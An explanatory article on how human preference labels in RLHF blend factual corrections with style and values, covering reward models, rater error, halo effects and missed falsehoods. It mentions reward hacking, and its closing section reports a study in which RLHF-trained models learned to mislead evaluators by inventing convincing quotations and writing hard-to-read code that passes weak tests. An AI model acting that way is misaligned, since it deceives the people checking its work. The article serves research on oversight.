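# Separating factual corrections from matters of taste in human preference labels

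## What a preference label records

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions well. They then train it further, partly on people's choices between answers. A person, called a rater, reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The record of that pick is a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of labels, train a second model to predict the picks, and adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

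Developers no longer use RLHF for everything. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that has to pass tests, they train on the result of that check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's published recipe for training an open model, puts seven other stages first and keeps RLHF for "open-ended quality where no hard verifier exists". Most explanations of history or medicine fall into that category. They are full of statements that are true or false, but no program checks them, so a label mixes any factual correction with everything else the rater thought about the answer.

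### How a rater makes one

Early studies collected preference labels loosely. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had raters chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn and choose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Raters marked the strength of each preference on a scale, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

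*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project screened about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but the instructions changed for the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one if the stakes were low. A rater who followed the instructions carefully could therefore have given the same pair of answers opposite labels at the two stages.

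*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent project from NVIDIA, collected labels on about 40,000 pairs of responses, with three to five raters for each pair. Raters use a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They cannot record a tie, but they can declare that neither response is valid. They also write a justification of 10 to 50 words. They may use a search engine to check claims but may not use a chatbot. The team then averages the three closest ratings. If those three lie more than two points apart, it drops the pair, on the ground that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. The filter therefore removes disagreements about taste along with disagreements that may well come from an undetected mistake.

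Whether raters can declare a tie affects what a label records. The public comparison site Arena allows ties, but when a choice is forced, a rater who sees no difference in substance has to decide on some other basis. Both answers may also be wrong, and the chosen one is often just the better of the two, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### From labels to a trained model

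The second model, the one that predicts the picks, is a reward model. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. To fit such numbers to choices, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

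P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a rater picks A depends only on A's score minus B's, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

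Training then means choosing the model's parameters so that the observed labels come out as probable as possible. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log P(rater picks the chosen answer over the rejected one)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31 and the parameters change little. The loss rises to about 1.31 if the chosen answer is one point behind, and the parameters then change more, raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the other's. A ranking of several answers is split into pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. In the InstructGPT project, the reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the raters agreed among themselves.

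The formula does not include the rater's reason for a preference. Some teams have tried to use the strength of the preference as well. For Llama 2, Meta required a larger gap in score when the rater's preference was stronger, but dropped this for Llama 3 because it had stopped helping much. Strength measures how much better the rater found an answer, not why. Lambert writes in *Lecture 8* that the single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. In his example, a rater compares "Paris" with a longer answer that adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. The rater may have preferred it for the date, the tower or just the length, and a rater who did not look up the date would have made the same choice if the answer had given a different year.

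In the last step the language model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and an algorithm changes its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues maximised

r(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before this stage)

where β is a constant that sets how expensive it is to drift from the starting model. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a prediction of human choice, and a language model under enough pressure finds answers that score well without being good. Engineers call this reward hacking. Chang and colleagues run their RLHF stage last for this reason, to keep the exposure short. The stage still has large effects: on a creative-writing benchmark it raised their model's win rate from 38.6% to 53.0%. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip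 the reward model and train the language model on the labels directly, but the labels they start from are the same.

### Two answers about smallpox

Suppose a parent asks when smallpox ended, explaining that their daughter wants to know why nobody vaccinated her against it. A rater sees two answers.

- **The warm answer:** "What a lovely thing for her to ask! People from all over the world worked together to wipe smallpox out, one of the kindest things humanity has ever done, and in 1977 the World Health Organization declared it gone. She never needed the vaccine."
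- **The blunt answer:** "The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Children do not need the vaccine."

The blunt answer is right, because the declaration came in May 1980. The warm answer gives 1977, which is the year of the last naturally occurring case, in Somalia, so the mistake is easy to make and to overlook.

The date in the warm answer is a *factual error*: a statement that evidence shows to be false, whether or not the rater notices. A *perceived error* is a statement that the rater believes to be false, rightly or wrongly. Everything that evidence about the facts would not settle falls under *taste*, which has two parts. *Style* is length, layout, tone, confidence and complexity, as distinct from what the answer asserts. *Values* are the moral, political or social commitments that an answer expresses or takes for granted, such as the view that the eradication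 campaign was an act of kindness. A rater could turn down either answer on several of these grounds:

| Ground | Against the warm answer | Against the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The year is wrong, and the rater looks it up | None available |
| Mistaken perceived error | The rater thinks that children still get the vaccine | The rater remembers 1977 and takes 1980 for a slip |
| Style | It gushes, and the date comes late | It is curt, and a parent could not read it aloud to a child |
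| Values | The rater distrusts international bodies and dislikes the praise | The rater thinks that a child should hear what the campaign achieved |

A rater can have several reasons for a preference, and they can conflict. A rater may notice the wrong year, decide that a child will not care about a three-year error, and choose the warm answer anyway. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) object to single overall scores because they hide such trade-offs. They also found that raters miss many errors.

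A rater may also have no real reason for choosing one response over another. In *Position*, a paper on whether labels measure preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. They add that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two raters who disagreed over smallpox may therefore have been answering different questions, each consistently.

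### Cases that do not sort cleanly

The definitions leave some awkward cases, and any scheme for separating facts from taste has to decide what to do with them.

Evidence can establish that an event happened, but whether an answer should mention it depends on what the user wanted to know. In 1978, after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught the disease in a building that housed a laboratory researching the virus, and died. Neither answer mentions this death. The omission hardly matters for the parent's question, but it would ruin an answer to someone who asked when smallpox last killed a person. Wang and colleagues' guidelines combine false statements and omissions in one five-point score for "Correctness/Completeness", so a middling score can mean either, and only the checkboxes beside it show which.

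Emphasis is harder to classify. An answer could give the right year in half a sentence and then spend a paragraph on the rare deaths that the vaccine caused. Even if every sentence is true, a reader could come away believing that the vaccine did more harm than the disease. Evidence can show that this belief is false, so a rater who objects to the emphasis is much closer to correcting a fact than to expressing a taste.

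Some empirical claims also carry political weight. "Compulsory vaccination is what defeated smallpox" is a claim about causes, and historians can weigh compulsion against the tracing and containment of outbreaks. But a rater can't settle it with a quick search, and raters' views on present-day mandates are likely to influence how they read it. Until the evidence shows the claim to be false, a rejection could record either a perceived error or an objection to values, and the rater may not know which.

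The most troublesome label comes from the rater who wrongly remembers the date as 1977. This rater rejects the blunt answer, which has the correct date, and prefers the false one. The rater intends to correct a fact, but the label trains the model towards an error. Asking raters for their reasons would group this label with the valid corrections, and removing it would require checking the date against a source.

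### Why the difference matters

A factual correction holds for every user. The declaration came in 1980 whether or not a parent likes a warm tone, and even if nine raters in ten prefer an answer that says 1977. Tone can vary between users, because a model can be warm with one parent and blunt with another without wronging either. Some tastes should probably be ignored. For example, raters' liking for links that look scholarly but lead nowhere gives developers no reason to build a model that produces them.

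Judgements of fact and judgements of taste call for different handling. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs that raters can do. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. A developer who wants evidence about facts should pick raters for their knowledge, can treat agreement between them as a good sign, and can often take a majority vote. Raters who hold authority should be a random and representative sample, and low agreement among them is not a defect, because people differ.

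The case for majority voting on facts goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who showed that a large majority is almost certainly right if each voter is more likely right than wrong and voters err independently. When many raters share a false memory, neither condition holds. One rater who checks the smallpox date in a reference book is more reliable than ten who half-remember 1977.

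The distinction between fact and taste matters even if labels only extend the designers' wishes. Ouyang and colleagues say they are "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and on that view the date and the tone are both just things the designers want. But Coyne's treatment of mixed cases suggests a reason to separate them. Designers presumably want the date to be true, so they should choose raters who can check it rather than raters who resemble them, though resemblance may be exactly what they want when the label concerns tone.

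Coyne therefore recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining the results. Ghafouri and colleagues would first check whether a rater's response reflects any stable view. In two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A verdict that depends so heavily on raters' attention is a weak basis for a rule about tone or values that applies to every user.

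## Why a single choice does not reveal its reason

A label leaves out the rater's reason. Tens of thousands of labels together may supply this missing information, depending on which answers the developers paired, as simple algebra shows.

### The weighted sum

Give each answer a score for truth (T), for style (S) and for values (V), and suppose that a rater's overall score is a weighted sum of the three, with weights t, s and v. The Bradley–Terry model then fixes the log-odds of choosing A over B, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

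log-odds = t × ΔT + s × ΔS + v × ΔV

Here ΔT is A's truth score minus B's, and the other two differences are defined the same way. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) shows that fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the differences as inputs.

The sum is a simplification. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a sum of the same kind in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, and concede that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without preferring any separate feature of it. The sum also describes an easier task than a reward model's, because a reward model is not given T, S and V and has to infer them from the text. If even an analyst who knows all three scores cannot recover the weights, there is little reason to expect a reward model to do so.

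In the smallpox pair, suppose the right date earns one point for truth, the warm tone one for style, and the praise for the campaign one for values. The blunt answer then scores one point higher than the warm answer on truth and one point lower on both style and values. A rater who weights truth, style and values at 2, 1 and 0.5 has log-odds of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 of picking the blunt answer, and so picks it 62% of the time. A rater who gives truth a weight of 0.5 and ignores everything else picks it equally often, as does one who ignores truth and values but finds warmth irritating, with a style weight of −0.5. Even if we knew the 62%, we would have only one equation for three unknown weights, and a single label is not enough to estimate that percentage.

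### When truth and style always differ together

More pairs help only if they add different equations. Suppose that in every pair the more accurate answer is also the better written, by the same margin, so that ΔS = ΔT throughout. Then

log-odds = (t + s) × ΔT + v × ΔV

and the labels depend on t and s only through their sum. The table shows three raters whose weights add up to 2, choosing between answers that express the same values.

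| Truth weight | Style weight | Picks the accurate answer when it is better written | Picks the accurate answer when it is worse written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The dataset contains only pairs in which the accurate answer is better written, and the three raters behave identically on those pairs. A million labels would give a very precise estimate of the sum of the weights, 2, but would not show how that sum is divided between them. Bower and Balzano prove that labels can determine the weights only if the differences between answers span every dimension, meaning that no fixed combination of the differences is zero in every pair. This dataset fails that condition because ΔT − ΔS is zero in every pair.

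Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately produced this failure. In their simulation, a robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and during training the larger cube was always red. A program generated the preferences, so there was no rater error. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 98% of preferences in new scenes with the same colours, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. A model that used camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it had mostly learned to prefer red. On two such tasks, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved standard models only marginally.

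### Ninety pairs and ten

In real datasets, the accurate answer is rarely the better written one in every pair. Imagine 100 pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. The accurate answer is better written in 90 pairs and worse written in the other 10. Careful raters choose the accurate answer in all 100. A reward model that had learned only to pick the better writing would match 90 of their labels. A developer would probably be very happy with 90%, given that InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72%. The model would get the other 10 pairs wrong, and only those pairs would show that it had learned to judge writing instead of accuracy.

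Rater error makes the truth rule and the writing rule harder to tell apart. If raters mistakenly choose the false answer in a quarter of all pairs, the truth rule matches 75 of the 100 labels on average and the writing rule matches 70. In about one such dataset in thirteen, the writing rule would do at least as well as the truth rule. The mix of pairs also makes the weights on truth (t) and writing (s) harder to estimate, because the 90 pairs where the true answer is better written give information about t + s, and only the 10 where it is worse written give information about t − s. At that error rate, a developer would need about 280 pairs in the 90-to-10 mix to estimate the weights as precisely as with 100 pairs split evenly between the two kinds.

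Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested the effect of such correlations on written answers. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed the labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, then trained reward models on selections in which the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0 to 0.9. As the training correlation rose, accuracy on new pairs selected in the same way fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two scores were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap between the two kinds of test pairs was already about five points with no correlation in training, so the training correlation can't explain all of it, but the gap doubled as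 that correlation rose. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a developer who uses the dataset unfiltered should expect some of this loss.

Testing a reward model on new pairs similar to its training pairs will not expose the problem, and optimisation makes it worse. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports learned rewards that look "deceptively close to the true reward" on the training data but still produce the wrong behaviour when a system is trained to maximise them. If a reward model had learned to reward only good writing, a system trained to maximise its scores could produce well-written falsehoods, which the data hardly covered.

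### Caring and noticing

So far ΔT has been the real difference in truth, but raters act on the difference they perceive. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models a person's judgement as a sum over features, where each term is how strongly the person believes the feature is present multiplied by how much they like it. The sum does not include whether the feature is actually present. The paper describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and people watching on video approved because they believed it had succeeded.

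An estimated truth weight therefore mixes how much raters care about errors with how often they notice them. Suppose three groups of raters each judge 100 pairs of answers, with one false answer in each pair. The table shows how many times each group picks the accurate answer, first when both answers are equally well written and then when the false one has a style advantage of two points of log-odds.

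| Raters | Equal style | False answer better written |
|---|---|---|
| Notice 20 errors in 100 and reject every one they notice | 60 | 30 |
| Notice every error but give truth a weight of only 0.4 | 60 | 17 |
| Notice every error, but only one rater in five cares, and that one always rejects it | 60 | 30 |

Suppose style is equal in 100 pairs that each contain one false answer. The raters who seldom notice errors reject the false answer in 20 pairs and pick at random in the other 80, so they choose the true answer about 20 + 40 = 60 times. The attentive raters who care little about errors also choose it about 60 times, because a truth weight of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of choosing the true answer. A reward model trained on either group learns the same truth weight. But time and a search engine could raise the inattentive raters from 60 to 100, and would not change the choices of raters who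 had already seen the errors and hardly minded them.

Pairs that vary in style can distinguish these two groups, but not the inattentive raters from the group in which one rater in five cares about errors. A developer could separate those by following individual raters across many pairs, since inattentive raters all miss most errors, while in the other group the same few people reject every error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets do not reliably include rater IDs and usually lack any direct measure of the rater's state.

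False memories can even turn the weight negative. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers that differ only in the smallpox date. Ten look it up, 30 wrongly remember 1977, and 60 ignore the date and choose at random. The right answer gets 40 votes, 10 from the raters who looked it up and about 30 from those who chose at random. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to penalise the truth, although all 100 raters might hate false statements.

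Researchers who study consumer choice ran into this problem earlier, when they tried to estimate how many people ignore an attribute such as price. The usual model gave each person either a weight of zero or a fixed weight shared by everyone else. One such study implied that 90% of people ignored cost. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (2013), Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues let the non-zero weights vary from person to person in three datasets. The models fitted better, and the share of people who seemed to ignore an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero. Many of the people the usual model counted as ignoring an attribute probably just cared little about it.

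Economists also have trouble inferring people's aims from their choices, because choices depend on beliefs too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. A proposer may offer an even split to be fair, or because they believe a lower offer would be refused. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of aims with three sets of beliefs about what the other player will accept. Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four want only to maximise their own money. An economist who assumes that proposers know what the other player will accept may therefore misjudge their aims. Similarly, a developer who assumes that raters notice errors may conclude that a rater didn't care about an error the rater had missed.

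No amount of choice data is guaranteed to reveal why raters chose as they did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot be split uniquely into what an agent wants and how it decides, even by favouring simple explanations. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if an analyst knows what people believed about each thing they judged and those beliefs varied enough. If raters never notice an error, their beliefs about truth never vary, and their choices are compatible with any weight they might place on truth.

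### Weights that change from one comparison to the next

All of this assumes that a rater applies the same weights to every pair, which people don't always do. Bower and Balzano discuss a study in which people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B every time and B beat C 67% of the time, so under any fixed scoring A would almost always beat C, but it did so only 70% of the time. They attribute this to people using the features that stand out in a particular pair and ignoring the rest. Similarly, a rater who sees two answers of very different lengths may never compare the dates.

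Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, start from weights of this kind. For each prompt and pair of answers, they posit a list of quality dimensions z, such as factual accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, and a list of weights w that holds for that comparison alone. An ordinary reward model compresses the two lists into one number, roughly the weighted sum of the dimensions. The team at Alibaba describes two resulting ambiguities:

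- For a single sample, the label does not show which dimensions decided the choice, so the model falls back on patterns in similar samples.
- Across the dataset, if many of the preferred answers are detailed or polite, the model may raise the weight of detail or politeness everywhere, including where neither matters.

The formulation sorts reward models by where they get z and w. A Bradley–Terry model never receives them. A conditional model receives them as input. This works when developers can specify the criteria in advance, as in fact-checking, but works poorly in open conversation. A generative reward model critiques the answers before choosing the better one, so it has to state its criteria. Developers usually check only its final choice, but they can also train its critiques on human ones.

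Checking only which answer a model chose doesn't show whether it chose for the right reason. In one of the team's examples, a model compares two answers on the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and picks the same one as the human critic because of its structure. The human had picked it because the other answer contained historical errors. Among correct choices, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques (both models are from 2025). A critique counts as flawed when its main points differ from a human's, so these figures depend on the human having found the real fault. The formulation has the same limit, even though it treats z as the answers' actual qualities. Wang and colleagues expect a false answer to a knowledge question to typically lose however polite it is, but this holds only if raters notice that it is false.

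Weights can also depend on who wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and also like technical answers, so a reward model cannot separate the effect of the question from the taste of the person asking. They tested this with Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Three kinds of reward model trained on this data scored just under 55% when predicting judgements with the aims swapped, so that the first set was judged for harmlessness and the second for helpfulness.

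### Information that breaks the tie

Developers can add several kinds of information to the bare choice:

- Pairs in which truth and style vary independently separate the truth weight from the style weight, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes adding approximations of such pairs to the training data.
- Further questions can settle what comparisons leave open: *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two yes-or-no quality ratings per answer recover both its average score and the spread around it, which comparisons alone cannot do.
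- Rationales point to the feature behind a choice, and with the reason "the cube is larger" attached to each label, Hwang and colleagues reached 82% accuracy after the colour swap, against 60% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons.
- Several raters per pair show whether people agree on a choice, although *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices, unlike picks of the best of three, cannot reveal how preferences correlate.
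- Outside fact-checks establish which answer is false and, together with a question about what the rater believed, separate raters who missed an error from raters who saw it and did not mind.

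## Whether raters notice false statements

A preference label cannot record a correction that the rater never made, and even attentive, well-paid raters miss a lot of errors.

### Marked errors and overall scores

Hosking and colleagues compared the errors that raters mark in a text with the overall score that other raters give it. They used 900 texts, some by four language models from 2023 and some by people, written in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to ten questions about each text:

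- Is it harmful or offensive?
- Does it contain grammar or spelling mistakes?
- Does it overstep what a chatbot can do, for instance by offering to make a phone call?
- Does it repeat itself?
- Does it refuse a reasonable request?
- Does it ignore the requested format or length?
- Does it include irrelevant material?
- Is it factually incorrect?
- Does it misrepresent information in the request?
- Does it contradict itself?

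A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers fitted a Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each weight estimates how far the overall score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten types of error had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. The other four types occurred in under 1% of texts, so their zero weights are poor evidence that raters do not mind them.

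Raters may have missed the factual errors, so the low weight on those errors doesn't show that they were indifferent to truth. The regression used the errors that the first group had marked, so a false statement that everyone missed counted as true. The researchers had told the first group to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they didn't tell the second group to do so.

The first group also gave overall scores after looking for errors, and these scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the second group's were. Checking for errors probably made raters give them more weight, although some of the difference may be because the same people judged both the errors and the overall quality.

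Raters agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The researchers attributed the gap to effort, since anyone can see a refusal but checking a fact takes work. Even the 0.64 may overstate how well raters notice errors, because five raters who all miss a false date still count as agreeing perfectly.

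### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers to see whether style changed how many errors raters found. They gave each model a hidden instruction to write cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, or gave it no instruction about style. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

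| Style of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When the model had no instruction about style, crowdworkers marked errors in about a fifth as many answers as the researchers did. For authoritative answers, they marked errors in less than a tenth as many. Among the first three styles, crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest, and the fewest in the authoritative answers, which had the most. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that an authoritative tone makes a model more accurate. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

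The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is too large to be sampling error, but the differences between styles are less certain. The 300 answers were split over five styles, or about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is around two answers. The researchers also served as the expert raters and knew what they were testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The exact rates come from 2023 models and may not hold for current ones.

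A third group of raters scored how assertive and how complex the answers were. Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with assertiveness doesn't show whether raters reward confidence or read confidence into answers that are good for other reasons. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality score, while Cohere's Command sounded less so. The researchers offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

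In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used machine-written answers with deliberate flaws, so they knew in advance which answers were false. Crowdworkers, experts and language models compared the answers in pairs. Answers with factual errors ranked above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji also tried separate comparisons for accuracy, helpfulness and language. This clearly improved the language models' judgements of accuracy. It did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgements, and a separate question about accuracy is little help to a rater who has not noticed the error.

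### Measuring a halo effect

Raters can also report errors that are not there. Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers that the same model had written for a different request. For example, the blunt answer about smallpox would be useless under a question about making sloe gin, but it would still be true. Raters scored the misplaced answer below the one shown beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They rightly marked it down for relevance and for misrepresenting the request, and they did not mark it down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

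This is a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences scores for separate qualities. Raters may miss errors when the impression is good or suspect them when it is bad. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, warn that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine had measured the factual correctness or completeness of language models with rating scales, which are open to this bias.

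A high correlation between scores for two qualities does not prove a halo effect, because the qualities may really go together. Suppose a strong model is accurate in 90% of its answers and clear in 90%, while a weak model manages 50% for each. Suppose also that accuracy and clarity are unrelated within each model. If a rater judged an equal number of answers from both models perfectly, the accuracy and clarity scores would still correlate at about 0.19. Correlations between ratings in datasets such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer therefore cannot by themselves show how much raters' overall impressions influenced their scores.

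Researchers need a baseline for the correlation. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowdworkers in Japan score 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task asked about either one criterion or all five. Both conditions used the same texts, so the texts' qualities could not explain any difference between them. When workers scored all five criteria together, the variance among one worker's five scores fell from 0.54 to 0.34 for a review and from 0.56 to 0.40 for a profile.

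A halo effect may not explain all of this fall. Workers who scored everything together also avoided the ends of the scale, and their scores on a single criterion varied less from one text to the next. Scoring criteria separately doesn't remove overall impressions, since a worker who dislikes a text can mark it down for spelling without seeing any other question. It also cost Ito and Kashima twice as much, because they paid two cents for each single-criterion task and five cents for all five criteria together. None of their criteria concerned facts, and a rater who doesn't know the facts has more reason to fall back on an overall impression.

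A statistical model can supply the comparison instead. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a method from educational testing to test language models that grade student essays. The method predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion. If a grader often scores the same essays above prediction for both grammar and argument, the shared surplus indicates a halo effect. Asking the models about each criterion in a separate call halved the halo effect.

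The size of the halo effect also depends on the scoring scheme and the texts. Sunkavalli first compared language models grading Brazilian essays with people grading American ones, and the models seemed to show at least as strong an effect as trained people. When both graded essays from the same tests, there was no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models. A developer testing whether a new rating form reduces the halo effect should therefore try the old and new forms on the same answers.

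### What raters skip

A rater cannot notice a false statement without reading it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters read by blurring the text and revealing only the part under the mouse pointer. They recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, and three people judged each pair.

Raters seldom skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. This suggests many raters decide partway through. Stopping early does little harm if the rater has already seen a serious fault, but a false statement near the end of the chosen answer can go into the training data as part of the better response.

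Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people would rather confirm that their choice is good than that the alternative is bad. Rereading the chosen answer could expose an error in it, but a rater who has wrongly rejected the true answer might benefit more from rereading that one.

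Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, so agreement is not a sign that raters read everything. Neither figure could come near 100%, because readers skip short and predictable words. Raters who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed moved back and forth between the two answers more often, probably because they were undecided.

The study did not test whether the skipped passages contained errors, so it cannot show how many errors raters missed by skipping. Reading through a small moving window is also slower and less natural than ordinary reading, and some participants complained about it. The researchers suggest that designers add comprehension questions about the later parts of answers, which would at least show whether a rater had read that far.

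### Training on approval

Missed errors matter more once a language model trains on raters' approval, because training can favour the kinds of error that raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claim that this happens unintentionally under ordinary training. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and articles, and another to write short programs. People judged whether each model's outputs from before and after RLHF were correct.

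The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. They could read the full passage and were paid more for a correct decision. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so someone who reads 250 words a minute would read about a fifth of one in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

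The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on human judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing two very easy tests, which imitated the simple tests people wrote in a pilot study. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
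|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, people's decisions about the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. People used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not making less effort. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it no longer argued for one answer and then switched to the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so people relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

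Other researchers later examined the training code and dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. The reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage, so they could not distinguish a true argument from a plausible one. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the model could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it, training could teach little except how to sound right. The programming model had a milder version of the same problem, because the training code cut off about a third of the task descriptions.

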